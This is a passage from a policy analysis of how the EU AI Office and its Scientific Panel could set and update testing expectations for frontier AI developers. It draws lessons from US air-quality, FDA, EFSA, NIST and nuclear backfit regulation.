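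Other improvements would need an amendment to the implementing regulation, which a committee of member states would vote on. One would require the AI Office to answer each opinion publicly, with reasons, by a fixed date. Another would let the panel's drafters read the relevant parts of developers' Model Reports. The Office already has these reports, but the regulation gives panel members no general right to see them. Companies do much of their testing in private, so a rapporteur can't easily judge the forefront of a field from published work alone.

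Members' time would limit how many questions the panel could take on. Each opinion would normally need a rapporteur and two contributors. If each of the five areas of work produced four contested questions a year, the 20 opinions would require 60 places, so each member would have to serve once a year on average. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, although the AI Office can refuse them if the panel has no capacity. The panel could probably handle 20 carefully chosen questions a year, but not every claim that somebody submits.

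Giving the panel power to make binding decisions would be a much larger change. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act, and EU case law going back to 1958 limits how much discretion the institutions can delegate to other bodies. The argument for binding power is that a government could press the Commission to ignore an inconvenient finding, and an adviser could not prevent that. Publishing the panel's opinions and requiring a reply would make such pressure harder to hide, while leaving the final decision with the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament. That is the better arrangement for questions about how much risk is tolerable, because scientific expertise can't settle them.

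## How expert committees have fared in other sectors

Governments have used scientific committees in other fields for decades, so there is a record of what happens when officials dislike the advice. Three cases are especially useful for judging the AI panel: the US committee that advises on air pollution limits, the US committees that vote on new medicines, and the EU panels that assess food safety.

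### Air quality and the fine-particle limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants. Every five years the agency's head, the Administrator, must complete a "thorough review" of the limits and the science behind them. EPA staff first survey the research in an Integrated Science Assessment, then set out options in a policy assessment. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which Congress created in 1977, reviews both documents and recommends whether to change the limits. The Administrator then proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule.

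The limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court has held that the EPA may not consider cost when setting it. The Administrator appoints CASAC's seven members and doesn't have to follow their advice. But the Administrator must publish reasons for any important departure from it, as the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Judges give CASAC's advice a lot of weight. A lawyer's commentary, Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), even calls agreement with CASAC "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a rule to survive in court. Every administration therefore has a motive to choose the members carefully.

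The longest dispute has been over fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can pass through the lungs into the blood. In December 2012 the EPA cut the annual limit from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre (Weinhold, 2013, *New Primary Standard Set for Fine Particulate Matter*). The statute sets a five-year timetable for reviews, but this one was overdue, and the agency acted only after a court order.

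The EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) has seven members, too few to cover everything from air chemistry to heart disease, so the agency used to add a panel of specialists for each pollutant. The panel on particles had 20 specialists. The agency disbanded it on 10 October 2018 and had replaced all seven CASAC members by the end of the year, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Five days after disbanding the panel, the agency published a 1,881-page draft science assessment for CASAC to review.

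Chris Frey, a former CASAC chair who had served on the panel, described what happened next in an NC State interview, *EPA Disbanded This Panel of Clean-Air Experts*. In April 2019 the new committee told the Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, that no group of seven was enough for such a complex review, and asked him to restore the panel or form a similar one. Wheeler said he had disbanded the panel to speed up the review. He refused the request and instead appointed 12 consultants to answer the committee's written questions.

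The former panel members met anyway, in October 2019, with travel money from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They recommended a limit between 8 and 10, according to the group's report, *The Experts Have Spoken*. CASAC was divided. Some members thought the evidence linking fine particles to death and serious illness was too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to studies that had found such links in places already below the limit. Wheeler took the first view and kept the limit at 12 in December 2020. Because CASAC had given no single recommendation, he could choose a side without departing from its advice. And because the former panel no longer had official status, the EPA only had to consider its report along with other public comments.

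A new Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed all of CASAC's members in March 2021. The EPA (2021) said its reasons included the disbanding of the specialist panels, irregular appointments and a 2017 rule that had barred scientists with EPA research grants from serving. Two of the dismissed members returned. The new committee, again helped by a specialist panel, concluded unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11, and the EPA chose 9 in March 2024.

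### Whether the 2024 limit was better founded

By 2024 there was more evidence, and more specialists had examined it. But the committee's unanimity is weaker support than it looks. PBS's *EPA chief reinstates science advisory board he dismantled* names the committee's chair as Lianne Sheppard, who had served on the disbanded panel. She had also co-written *The need for a tighter particulate-matter air-quality standard* (Frey, Adams and colleagues, 2020), a medical journal article arguing for a lower limit. The two groups' agreement on a range of 8 to 10 is therefore not independent confirmation. Two members served under both administrations, and one of them, who had supported 12 in the earlier review, concluded after the newer studies came out that it was inadequate. This is better evidence that the science changed as well as the committee, though it comes from only one person.

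The two Administrators also used the studies differently. In 2020 Wheeler gave weight to the average pollution level across the main studies, 13.5, and noted that the limit was already lower. In 2024 Regan set the limit just below 9.3, the lowest level reported in a key study. In a made-up example, five studies find harm in populations exposed to average levels of 10, 12, 13, 15 and 17.5. The mean is 13.5, so a regulator who looks at the mean can keep a limit of 12, while one who looks at the lowest figure must go below 10. Both can read the studies correctly and still set different limits because they disagree about how cautious to be.

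### A change of government

The second Trump administration dismissed CASAC again in January 2025. The EPA said it wanted to reverse the committee's "politicization". It did not announce new members until March 2026 (EPA, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members*, 2026), so CASAC had no members for more than 13 months. The new chair, Tony Cox, also led the committee during the divided review. Two of the other six work for manufacturers, one of steel and one of carbon black, and two work for state environmental agencies.

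In November 2025 the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's own 2024 rule on fine particulate matter. Proposing a new limit would have required public comment and a fresh explanation of the science. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request as part of a wider pattern in which an administration asks judges to remove rules it no longer wants to defend.

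The judges refused in June 2026. They held that the EPA may revise a limit before the five years are up without repeating the full review, because otherwise it couldn't respond promptly to new science. They also accepted Regan's reasons for lowering the limit, including the new studies and CASAC's unanimous advice. They added that the evidence would also have supported limits other than 9.

The limit therefore remains at 9, but its future is uncertain. A district court has given the EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that exceed it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). Business groups and 25 states have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026).

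Three administrations have replaced the committee's members since 2018. The most recent could not remove the limit just by changing the advisers and withdrawing its support, because the reasons from 2024 were on the record and judges could read them. Foley Hoag suggests this protection may weaken, because courts could stop deferring to a committee whose membership changes with every election.

### Votes on American medicines

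The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consult an advisory committee when deciding whether to approve a drug. The company and the FDA's own reviewers present their evidence at a public meeting, where members of the public can also speak. The committee then discusses questions that FDA staff have written. Its voting members answer some of these with a yes or no, or abstain. They vote simultaneously, so that nobody can copy an influential colleague's vote, and then explain their votes one by one. The FDA does not have to follow the result.

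Two studies measured how often the FDA follows its advisory committees. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of the recommendations. In three-quarters of these disagreements, it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, studied 409 meetings on human drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes on approvals, withdrawals and safety measures. Among drugs considered for first approval, the FDA approved 97% of those the committees supported and turned down 67% of those they opposed.

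The studies differ on whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisers. In Daval and colleagues' figures for first approvals, the FDA rarely rejected a drug after a favourable vote but approved a third of drugs after an unfavourable one. The studies cover different periods and kinds of decision, and how long researchers follow a drug may also matter. The FDA sometimes turns down a drug that its committee supported and then approves it a few years later, which researchers would count as a disagreement after one year but as agreement after five.

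High agreement doesn't show that the committee's votes changed the FDA's decisions, or that either was right. The FDA's reviewers see the same data as the committee and publish their own analysis before the meeting, so both may reach the same conclusion independently, or the reviewers may persuade the committee.

The dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows why it matters who writes the questions a committee votes on. One of two large trials suggested a benefit, and the other didn't. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that reasoning.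 Three advisers resigned in protest. In 2024 the manufacturer, Biogen, announced that it would stop selling the drug, but said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness, so it did not settle who was right.

Pham-Kanter (2014, *Milbank Quarterly*) looked at whether financial ties affected committee members' votes between 1997 and 2011. On average, members had a 52% chance of voting in the company's favour. The figure was 63% for those with a financial interest only in that company and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board only for that company. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. These are correlations, and a company may recruit people who already admire its products, but they suggest that an exclusive tie to one company deserves more suspicion than ties to several competitors.

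The FDA has been consulting its committees less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on human drugs in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The pandemic may explain part of the drop, but the decline began before it. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's chief drug regulator, said the agency wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs. The decline has come despite a US law that requires the FDA to give reasons if it approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee. The agency can do so in a short summary in its letter to the company.

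### EU food safety and the separation of science from politics

The EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after the mad cow disease crisis had destroyed much of the public's trust in official advice about food. Under its founding law, EFSA assesses how dangerous something is, while the Commission and the member states decide what to do about it.

The Commission, the European Parliament or a member state can send EFSA a question, or EFSA can take up a subject itself. A panel of outside scientists adopts an opinion by majority, and EFSA publishes it with any minority opinions. The Commission then proposes a measure. It must take the opinion into account, but may consider other legitimate factors and the precautionary principle. Member states usually vote on the proposal.

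The EU's review of the weedkiller glyphosate illustrates this arrangement. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", and a few months later EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The cancer agency relied on published research and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate, while EFSA concentrated on the pure substance and also used unpublished company studies. The Commission at first proposed renewing the approval for up to 15 years. In 2017 member states agreed to only five, although EFSA had not changed its assessment, so it was clear that politicians rather than scientists had chosen the shorter period.

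In some areas, such as genetically modified food, the law requires the Commission to explain a departure from EFSA's opinion. The EU's General Court set a demanding standard for such explanations in 2002, when Pfizer challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The ban went against the advice of a scientific committee that predated EFSA. The court upheld the ban but ruled that an institution that disregards a committee's conclusions must give specific reasons, at a scientific level at least comparable to that of the committee's opinion.

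Separating assessment from decision did not protect EFSA from criticism over its experts' interests. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors concluded that neither EFSA nor the three other EU agencies it examined managed conflicts of interest adequately. The chair of EFSA's management board resigned that year to join an industry-funded research institute, and the European Parliament delayed approval of the agency's accounts. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in 2013 that more than half of EFSA's 209 experts had a conflict of interest, and put the share at 46% in 2017. The group counted many ties that EFSA's rules allowed, so the experts it counted had not necessarily broken the rules or given biased advice.

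EFSA tightened its rules in 2017. Scientists must normally wait two years after working for a company before they can join a panel that deals with its products, and private companies may provide no more than 25% of the research budget that an expert manages in the panel's field. After more than a million people signed a petition about glyphosate, the EU also changed how companies supply evidence. Since March 2021 they have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. EFSA publishes the studies at an early stage, except for confidential information, and the Commission can pay for new studies to check a disputed finding. Other scientists can therefore check the evidence as well as the experts' declarations, so the public depends less on any one panel.

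### The three systems compared

| | CASAC | FDA committees | EFSA panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The head of the EPA | The FDA | EFSA's management board, after an open call |
| Who sets the question? | The Clean Air Act, with details from the EPA | The FDA | The Commission, Parliament, a member state or EFSA itself |
| Must the regulator respond publicly? | Yes, if it departs from the advice in an important respect | No general duty to answer a vote | Under some laws, if the Commission departs from the opinion |
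| What happens to dissent? | The committee reports divided views | Members explain their individual votes in public | EFSA publishes minority opinions |

The three cases provide better evidence about accountability than about accuracy. A duty to give reasons helped preserve the fine-particle limit after a change of government. The FDA had no duty to put its reasoning to its committee, so it could approve aducanumab on a ground that its advisers had not voted on. None of the cases proves that a formal committee is right more often than officials would be on their own, because there is no independent record of the right answers.

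### Which features the AI panel shares

The EU's Scientific Panel most resembles the FDA's committees, because the officials it advises choose its members and write most of the questions it answers. Like EFSA, it can start work on its own initiative. But the AI Office has no duty to respond to its opinions, so the panel lacks the protection that has mattered most for CASAC.

The panel is also less separate from the decision-makers than EFSA is. EFSA is a separate agency with its own staff and budget, whereas the panel's Secretariat comes partly from the AI Office. That makes it more important for the Office to publish each question with the panel's answer, and for members to be free to say that the Office asked the wrong question. If the Office asked whether a trial with 30 volunteers per group can reliably detect a doubling, the panel would say no. The Office might then accept the trial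 anyway because the developer had also run other tests. The panel's answer would not help anyone judge that decision unless the Office had also asked about those tests.

The panel is as easy to replace as CASAC. Its members' terms all end in 2028, so the Commission could then replace every member without dismissing anyone. Staggered terms, with half the places coming up each year, would make a sudden change harder and preserve some experience. The *Pfizer* ruling might give the panel's opinions some legal weight if the Commission ignored one when taking a binding decision against a developer, but the case concerned animal feed, and the courts have not yet decided whether its standard applies to advice on AI models.

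### Where the analogy fails

Pham-Kanter's finding may not apply to AI, because the market has so few developers. In medicine, an adviser with ties to several rival companies has mixed interests when one of them seeks approval. The AI panel would often consider questions that affect every developer in the same way, such as whether all of them should run larger trials. If an adviser had ties to three developers, all three would then have the same interest in the answer, and they would make up a large share of such a small industry. The AI Office should therefore be more cautious about ties to several developers when the question is about an expectation that applies to all of them, though perhaps not when it concerns a single model.

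EFSA's waiting period would be hard to copy for the same reason. Someone who has recently tested the most capable models has probably worked for one of the few companies that build them, or had a contract with one, and after two years away may no longer know the current methods well. The AI Office could instead let such experts give evidence and answer questions, but leave the drafting and any vote to members without recent ties to those companies.

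Evidence about AI models also changes faster than evidence about air pollution. Fine particles harm the body in much the same way from one decade to the next, so a study from 2010 can still inform a limit in 2024. But a test that revealed a danger in one version of an AI model may be too easy, or too familiar, for its successor a few months later, so a full review every five years would be too slow. The EPA's 2022 supplement to its science assessment, which covered only newer studies relevant to the decision, is a better example to follow. The D.C. Circuit's approval of it shows that judges can accept a partial update if the agency explains its reasons.

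The EPA can set a limit first and leave cost to a later stage. The AI Office can't separate the two as easily, because the measures it expects must be proportionate. The AI panel will therefore face more questions than CASAC does that mix scientific evidence with judgements about cost and acceptable risk. CASAC's members have split even though they don't have to consider cost.

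## How a finding becomes an expectation, and how fast

The Scientific Panel only advises, so even if it unanimously concluded that trials with 30 volunteers per group were too small, no developer would have to run a larger one. The AI Office would still have to turn that conclusion into something that companies act on. Amending the text is slow, and the Office's quicker instruments differ greatly in legal weight.

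### Instruments short of an amendment

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | Every developer | Do not bind developers or courts, but restrict how the Commission may act |
| Interpretive report | Anyone who reads it | None of its own |
| Message to signatories | Companies in the Signatory Taskforce | None, though it can show that a company had a warning |
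| Enforcement decision | The developer it names | Binds that developer, which can challenge it in court |
| Register of state-of-the-art measures | Every developer and the public | None, unless guidelines or decisions rely on it |

Guidelines restrict the Commission more than they restrict companies. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a cartel case from 2005, the Court of Justice held that once the Commission has announced how it will use a power, it cannot depart from that announcement in a particular case without good reason. A developer that follows guidelines therefore has a defence if the Commission later tries to fine it for doing so. Ignoring guidelines is not in itself illegal, but a developer that does so will struggle to argue that an inadequate test was an innocent mistake, because the Commission had published its view.

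Messages to signatories give much less protection. EU courts let a company rely on an official's assurance only if it was precise, unconditional and consistent. In July 2026 the AI Office advised companies to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, which was not precise enough to rely on. Eder and colleagues treat the Taskforce as a near-term way to tell developers what counts as state of the art. They also want a register, partly because everyone else needs to know this too.

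An enforcement decision has the most force but applies to the fewest developers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. If a developer avoided further action by promising to test 290 people per group, its rivals would infer that they should do the same. But the Commission would have settled the case without deciding whether a smaller trial was unlawful.

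### The report on Commitment 8

The European Commission's report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026, is an example of a document with influence but no binding force. Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing how the company manages risk, owning each risk and the response to it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 concerns the company's risk culture.

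The report interprets the measures as a lawyer would, by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It compares them with best practices in other safety-critical industries, recommends what companies should do first, and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The report does not bind companies, because the Commission can impose duties on them only through a legal act, such as a regulation or a decision, and the report is not one. The Code that it interprets is also voluntary. The report probably does not bind the AI Office either. The *Dansk Rørindustri* rule applies when an institution announces how it will act, and a report that sets out to answer a "research question" is hard to read as such an announcement.

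Signatories still have reason to follow the report. They accepted that the safety chapter should be read in line with AI Office guidance, and the report comes from the Commission department that the Office is part of. A company could reply that a research report is not guidance, but it would need a good explanation for not following the report.

A checklist could add to a duty without any announcement. The Code mentions internal and external auditors only "if available". If the AI Office started treating the lack of an internal auditor as a failing, it would turn an option into a requirement. That might be a good requirement, given how poorly companies did on internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' survey. But the Office should announce it in guidelines, which it would then have to follow itself. The Commission could also state on the front of each such report whether the Office intends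 to apply it.

### What a register would contain

If the register that Eder and colleagues propose is to guide developers, each entry must give more than the name of a method. A constructed entry for human uplift trials might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measuring how much a model helps untrained people with a hazardous laboratory task | Everyone |
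| Requirement | At least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest rise that would change the release decision | Everyone |
| Evidence | The power calculation, completed trials and any dissent on the Scientific Panel | Everyone |
| Task and scoring key | Full instructions for the volunteers and assessors | The AI Office, cleared evaluators and the developer's testing staff |
| Known weaknesses | The trial reveals little about trained attackers | Everyone, with exploitable details withheld |
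| Dates | Adopted 1 March 2027; applies to trials that begin after 1 June 2027; review due 1 March 2028 | Everyone |

Even within a company, access to the scoring key must be limited to a few people so that the answers stay out of the training data. A public body such as a national AI security institute could hold the key and score the trial itself.

Software security offers a precedent for retiring an entry. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes lists of cryptographic methods and labels each one acceptable, deprecated, disallowed, or acceptable only for reading old data. In 2005, researchers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method for fingerprinting digital files. NIST barred federal agencies from using it for most new digital signatures after 2013. Another team carried out a practical attack in 2017, and in 2022 NIST said agencies should stop using SHA-1 entirely by the end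 of 2030. Intermediate statuses let users switch in stages, but they also let agencies keep using SHA-1 for some purposes up to 25 years after the first attack was described.

An AI register would need shorter review periods and clear triggers. The AI Office could reconsider an entry when test questions leak, when another laboratory cannot reproduce the evidence, or when the newest models score close to full marks. High scores need not end an entry, because a cheap test can still serve as a first stage, but the entry should then direct developers whose models pass it to a harder test.

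The Office should keep retired entries in an archive with their dates. The Commission can fine a developer years after a test, and the archive would show what the Commission expected when the developer ran the test.

A developer that has done everything on the register may see no reason to do more, and an official who supervises 15 companies may be tempted to check only what it lists. The Code's definition partly addresses this risk, because a better method can be at the forefront before anyone adds it to the register. The Office could state that each entry is a minimum, but that would make the register much less useful to developers, who want to know when they have done enough.

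A limited assurance would balance these aims better. The AI Office could promise not to challenge a developer's choice of a listed method before the entry's review date, unless the developer knew of a serious flaw and did not disclose it. The promise would cover only the choice of method, not the conclusion the developer drew from the results. If a company ran a sound trial, found a large rise in success rates and released the model anyway, the register would not protect it.

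### Notice periods, existing models and non-signatories

The right notice period depends on what is changing. A developer needs little warning that 30 volunteers per group are too few to detect a doubling. It needs more if the Office asks for 290 per group, because the developer must then recruit 580 people and may have to delay a release. Three months might be reasonable for that. A year would be too long, because a developer that releases a model every four months could release three under the old test before the new one applied.

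If the possible harm is severe, the Office might have to ask for immediate changes. It should then publish its reasons as soon as it safely can, and should not penalise a company for a test that met the expectation in force when the test began.

Regulators should treat testing and redesign separately for models already on the market. A new test could be due at the next scheduled update of a signatory's Model Report. Developers can also feasibly add a filter to a model that runs on their own servers. Retraining may cost so much that withdrawing the model would make more sense, and neither retraining nor withdrawal helps with copies of the weights that people have downloaded. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines already accept that developers need not retrain models released before August 2025 where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

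Developers outside the Code, such as Meta, do not attend the Taskforce, which creates a separate fairness problem. The July 2025 guidelines suggest that these developers compare their measures with the Code's, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. The Code is therefore a reference point even for companies that rejected it. A public register would at least let them see the expectation on the same day as everyone else. The AI Office would still have to accept other methods that work equally well.

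### From a request to a fine

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before EU authorities, says supervision was "very cooperative" until August 2026. The first formal requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have drafted their documents and, where required, appointed a representative. A developer that still falls short can face increasingly serious measures.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition or safeguard |
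|---|---|---|
| Request, Article 91 | Demand documents and answers | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so | It must consult the AI Board first |
| Measures, Article 93 | Demand compliance or mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A demand for mitigation must follow an evaluation that raised serious, substantiated concern |
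| Fine, Article 101 | Impose a penalty for an intentional or negligent breach | The developer can answer preliminary findings and go to court |

The Commission does not have to take every step. It can fine a company for a misleading answer without testing its model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

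The European Commission's procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, give a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can reopen a closed case if a company breaks binding commitments or if the model's risks change significantly. It can also appoint Scientific Panel members as evaluators without a separate call for applications, so some of them may test models as well as advise. The rules set no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation or a case.

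They do set a deadline for fines, which is five years from the conduct, or from the day it ends if it continues. Each formal step by the Commission, including a request for information, restarts the five years, normally up to a maximum of ten. A developer that ran an inadequate trial in September 2026 could therefore be fined in 2031, or as late as 2036 if formal steps restarted the period. By then an official could easily assume that the developer should have known in 2026 what everybody has learned since, which is another reason to keep dated entries in a register.

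In an emergency, the Commission can act on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. It may then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, objected that the draft allowed interim measures only before formal proceedings open, and called the limit arbitrary. The final text kept the limit. The gap is less serious than it looks, because the Commission could still restrict a model under Article 93 once proceedings had begun.

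Uuk also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to let outside researchers submit evidence during proceedings. The final rules provide for neither. If the Commission tests a model, finds a method inadequate and settles the matter privately, only the company involved will learn from the finding and improve. Publishing a redacted summary would make the finding an expectation for the whole industry.

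By early December, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, though it had threatened to go further. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). This was the first time it had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. In October, Virkkunen said it was ready to take "all necessary steps" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

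In a November open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to go further. According to Uuk's newsletter, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also supported the letter, which called for the "full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines". Its backers argued that the newest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and that the summer's incidents had affected European systems.

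The case for an evaluation is strong because it would give the AI Office evidence independent of the developer's own account and could reveal a weakness that other companies share. The case for a fine or a recall is harder to judge while lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers models under test. If the Commission lost its first case on that point, the judgment could narrow its powers for years. But if it waits for perfect facts before using those powers, companies will take them less seriously.

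### The backfit rule in American nuclear regulation

US nuclear regulators have spent decades considering when to impose a new expectation on something already in operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards backfits, which are new demands on plants that already have a licence or permit, as an inherent part of regulation. It allows them only after a formal review, for the sake of "order, discipline, and predictability".

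The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* covers both new regulations and staff positions that interpret an existing regulation in a new or different way. An American reactor owner can therefore object to a change in interpretation as well as a change in the text. AI developers in the EU have no equivalent protection when the AI Office decides that "state of the art" now requires more.

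For an ordinary backfit, the NRC must show in a documented analysis that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis considers, among other things, the reduction in risk to the public and to workers, the cost of shutting the plant during the work, and whether added complexity could make the plant less safe.

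The NRC can skip this test when a plant must change to comply with an existing rule or its own written commitments, when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the NRC is redefining what adequate protection means. The NRC must still document its reasons, although in an emergency it can do so afterwards. If several methods would achieve adequate protection, the plant's owner can ordinarily choose among them and can consider cost when choosing.

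Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) backfit rule, cost has no role in deciding how much protection is adequate. The D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it left open the possibility of considering cost, and the NRC issued a corrected version in 1988. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed overhaul from 2026, would revise several parts of the NRC's regulations, including the part that contains the backfit rule.

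These distinctions apply to the uplift trials. If a developer has promised a trial that can reliably detect a doubling and runs one with 30 people per group, the AI Office would only be enforcing that promise by asking for more people. Deciding that a rise of ten percentage points is dangerous would redefine adequate protection. Once the AI Office had settled both questions, a demand for still larger trials would be an ordinary backfit, and the office would have to show that the extra information was worth the cost.

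### What the NRC did after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. A task force at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published 12 recommendations on 12 July. Some became requirements quickly, others took years, and the NRC rejected several.

| Measure | What the NRC decided | Date |
|---|---|---|
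| Portable equipment to keep reactors and fuel pools cool if a plant loses power | Ordered, as necessary for adequate protection | 12 March 2012 |
| Reliable vents on reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's | Ordered, as necessary for adequate protection | 12 March 2012 |
| Better water-level gauges in pools of spent fuel | Ordered, with an exemption from the backfit rule | 12 March 2012 |
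| Filters on those vents to catch radioactive material | Deferred for further study, then rejected | 19 March 2013; 19 August 2015 |
| Faster transfer of spent fuel from pools to dry containers | Rejected | 23 May 2014 |
| A general rule on accidents beyond those a plant was designed for | Adopted in weakened form | 24 January 2019 |

The orders of March 2012 came a year and a day after the accident, and plants had to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest. The NRC later replaced the order on vents with a stricter one that required the vents to work during a severe accident. It published the general rule on 9 August 2019, more than eight years after the accident. The commissioners had approved the rule by three votes to two, after the majority removed a requirement for plants to protect their emergency equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks.

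The filters show how the cost test works against precautions for rare disasters. NRC staff recommended them in November 2012, although the benefits they could put a figure on did not cover the cost. They relied partly on the value of having an extra barrier if others failed. In simplified form, the expected benefit is

$$B = f \times t \times D$$

where *f* is the yearly chance of the accident, *t* is the number of years the plant will run and *D* is the damage the measure would prevent. Take made-up figures of one accident in 50,000 years, 25 years of operation and $10 billion of avoided damage. The benefit is $5 million, so a filter that costs $15 million fails the test. It breaks even if the accident is three times as likely. Nuclear engineers can at least argue about a factor of three, since they have decades of data on pumps, valves and earthquakes. Nobody knows the yearly chance of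 a catastrophic loss of control over an AI model to anywhere near that precision, so an AI regulator that had to pass this test would lose nearly every time, or would win by choosing a convenient number.

The legal route affected how quickly the NRC's requirements changed. Measures that the NRC treated as essential became orders within a year, while those that needed a cost justification mostly failed. The NRC may still have been right about the filters. Its staff also concluded that moving spent fuel faster would bring only a small safety benefit, and money spent on that could not go to something better.

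The EU could adopt the rule's procedure without its cost threshold. The AI Office would state in each case whether it was enforcing an existing duty, redefining adequate safety or asking for an improvement, and publish its reasons. The principle of proportionality already requires it to consider the burden on developers. AI developers also need less protection for existing products than reactor owners do. A reactor may run for 60 years, so a rule that covered only new plants would leave most of the risk untouched for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an expectation that applies only to new models will soon cover most of what people use, apart from older models they have already downloaded.

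### How this compares with the pace of AI

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the most capable AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

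The change took about eight months, less time than the EU needed to write the first Code or the NRC needed to issue its first orders after Fukushima. Reviews of industrial emissions take several years. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and one test cannot show how fast AI improves in general. But a regulator that had relied in March on models being unable to do such tasks would have been badly out of date by Christmas. The gap of nearly 30 points between Astra's two scores also matters for safety testing, because a developer with a poor test setup can seriously underestimate its model.

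If new evidence is equally likely to arrive at any time, the average delay before it changes what developers must do is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{T}{2} + a + n$$

where *T* is the interval between reviews, *a* is the time needed to assess the evidence and write the result, and *n* is the notice period. For evidence that just misses a review, *T*/2 becomes *T*.

| Process | Interval | Assessment and drafting | Notice | Average delay | Longest delay |
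|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Code every two years | 24 months | 11 months, as for the first Code | 3 months | 26 months | 38 months |
| Standing process with two updates a year | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |

The figures for the standing process are assumptions, and three months is optimistic for a disputed question. Even so, a two-year review is too slow to keep a list of specific tests current. On average, it would take more than three times as long as models took to go from near zero to full marks on ARC-AGI-3. Even if drafting were cut to four months, the average would be 19 months. The two-year review is better suited to questions that change more slowly, such as which risks the Code covers and how much risk is tolerable, because new benchmark scores don't settle them.

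The standing process is much faster but still takes slightly longer than those eight months. Continuous updates would reduce the delay, but developers would have to meet requirements that kept changing. If a trial with 580 volunteers takes five months to organise and run, a company could finish it just as the requirement changed. Fixed update dates, with a separate route for emergencies, would let companies plan.

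The wording of an expectation can save more time than a faster procedure. If the AI Office names a particular cyber test, it must issue a new entry each time that test becomes too easy for models. It could instead require a test on which the newest models do not already score near the maximum, run with at least the tools and skill of a serious attacker. Developers would then have to move to a harder test without waiting for an announcement. They would have to judge for themselves when a test had become too easy, and could use the register to find harder ones that other experts had already checked.
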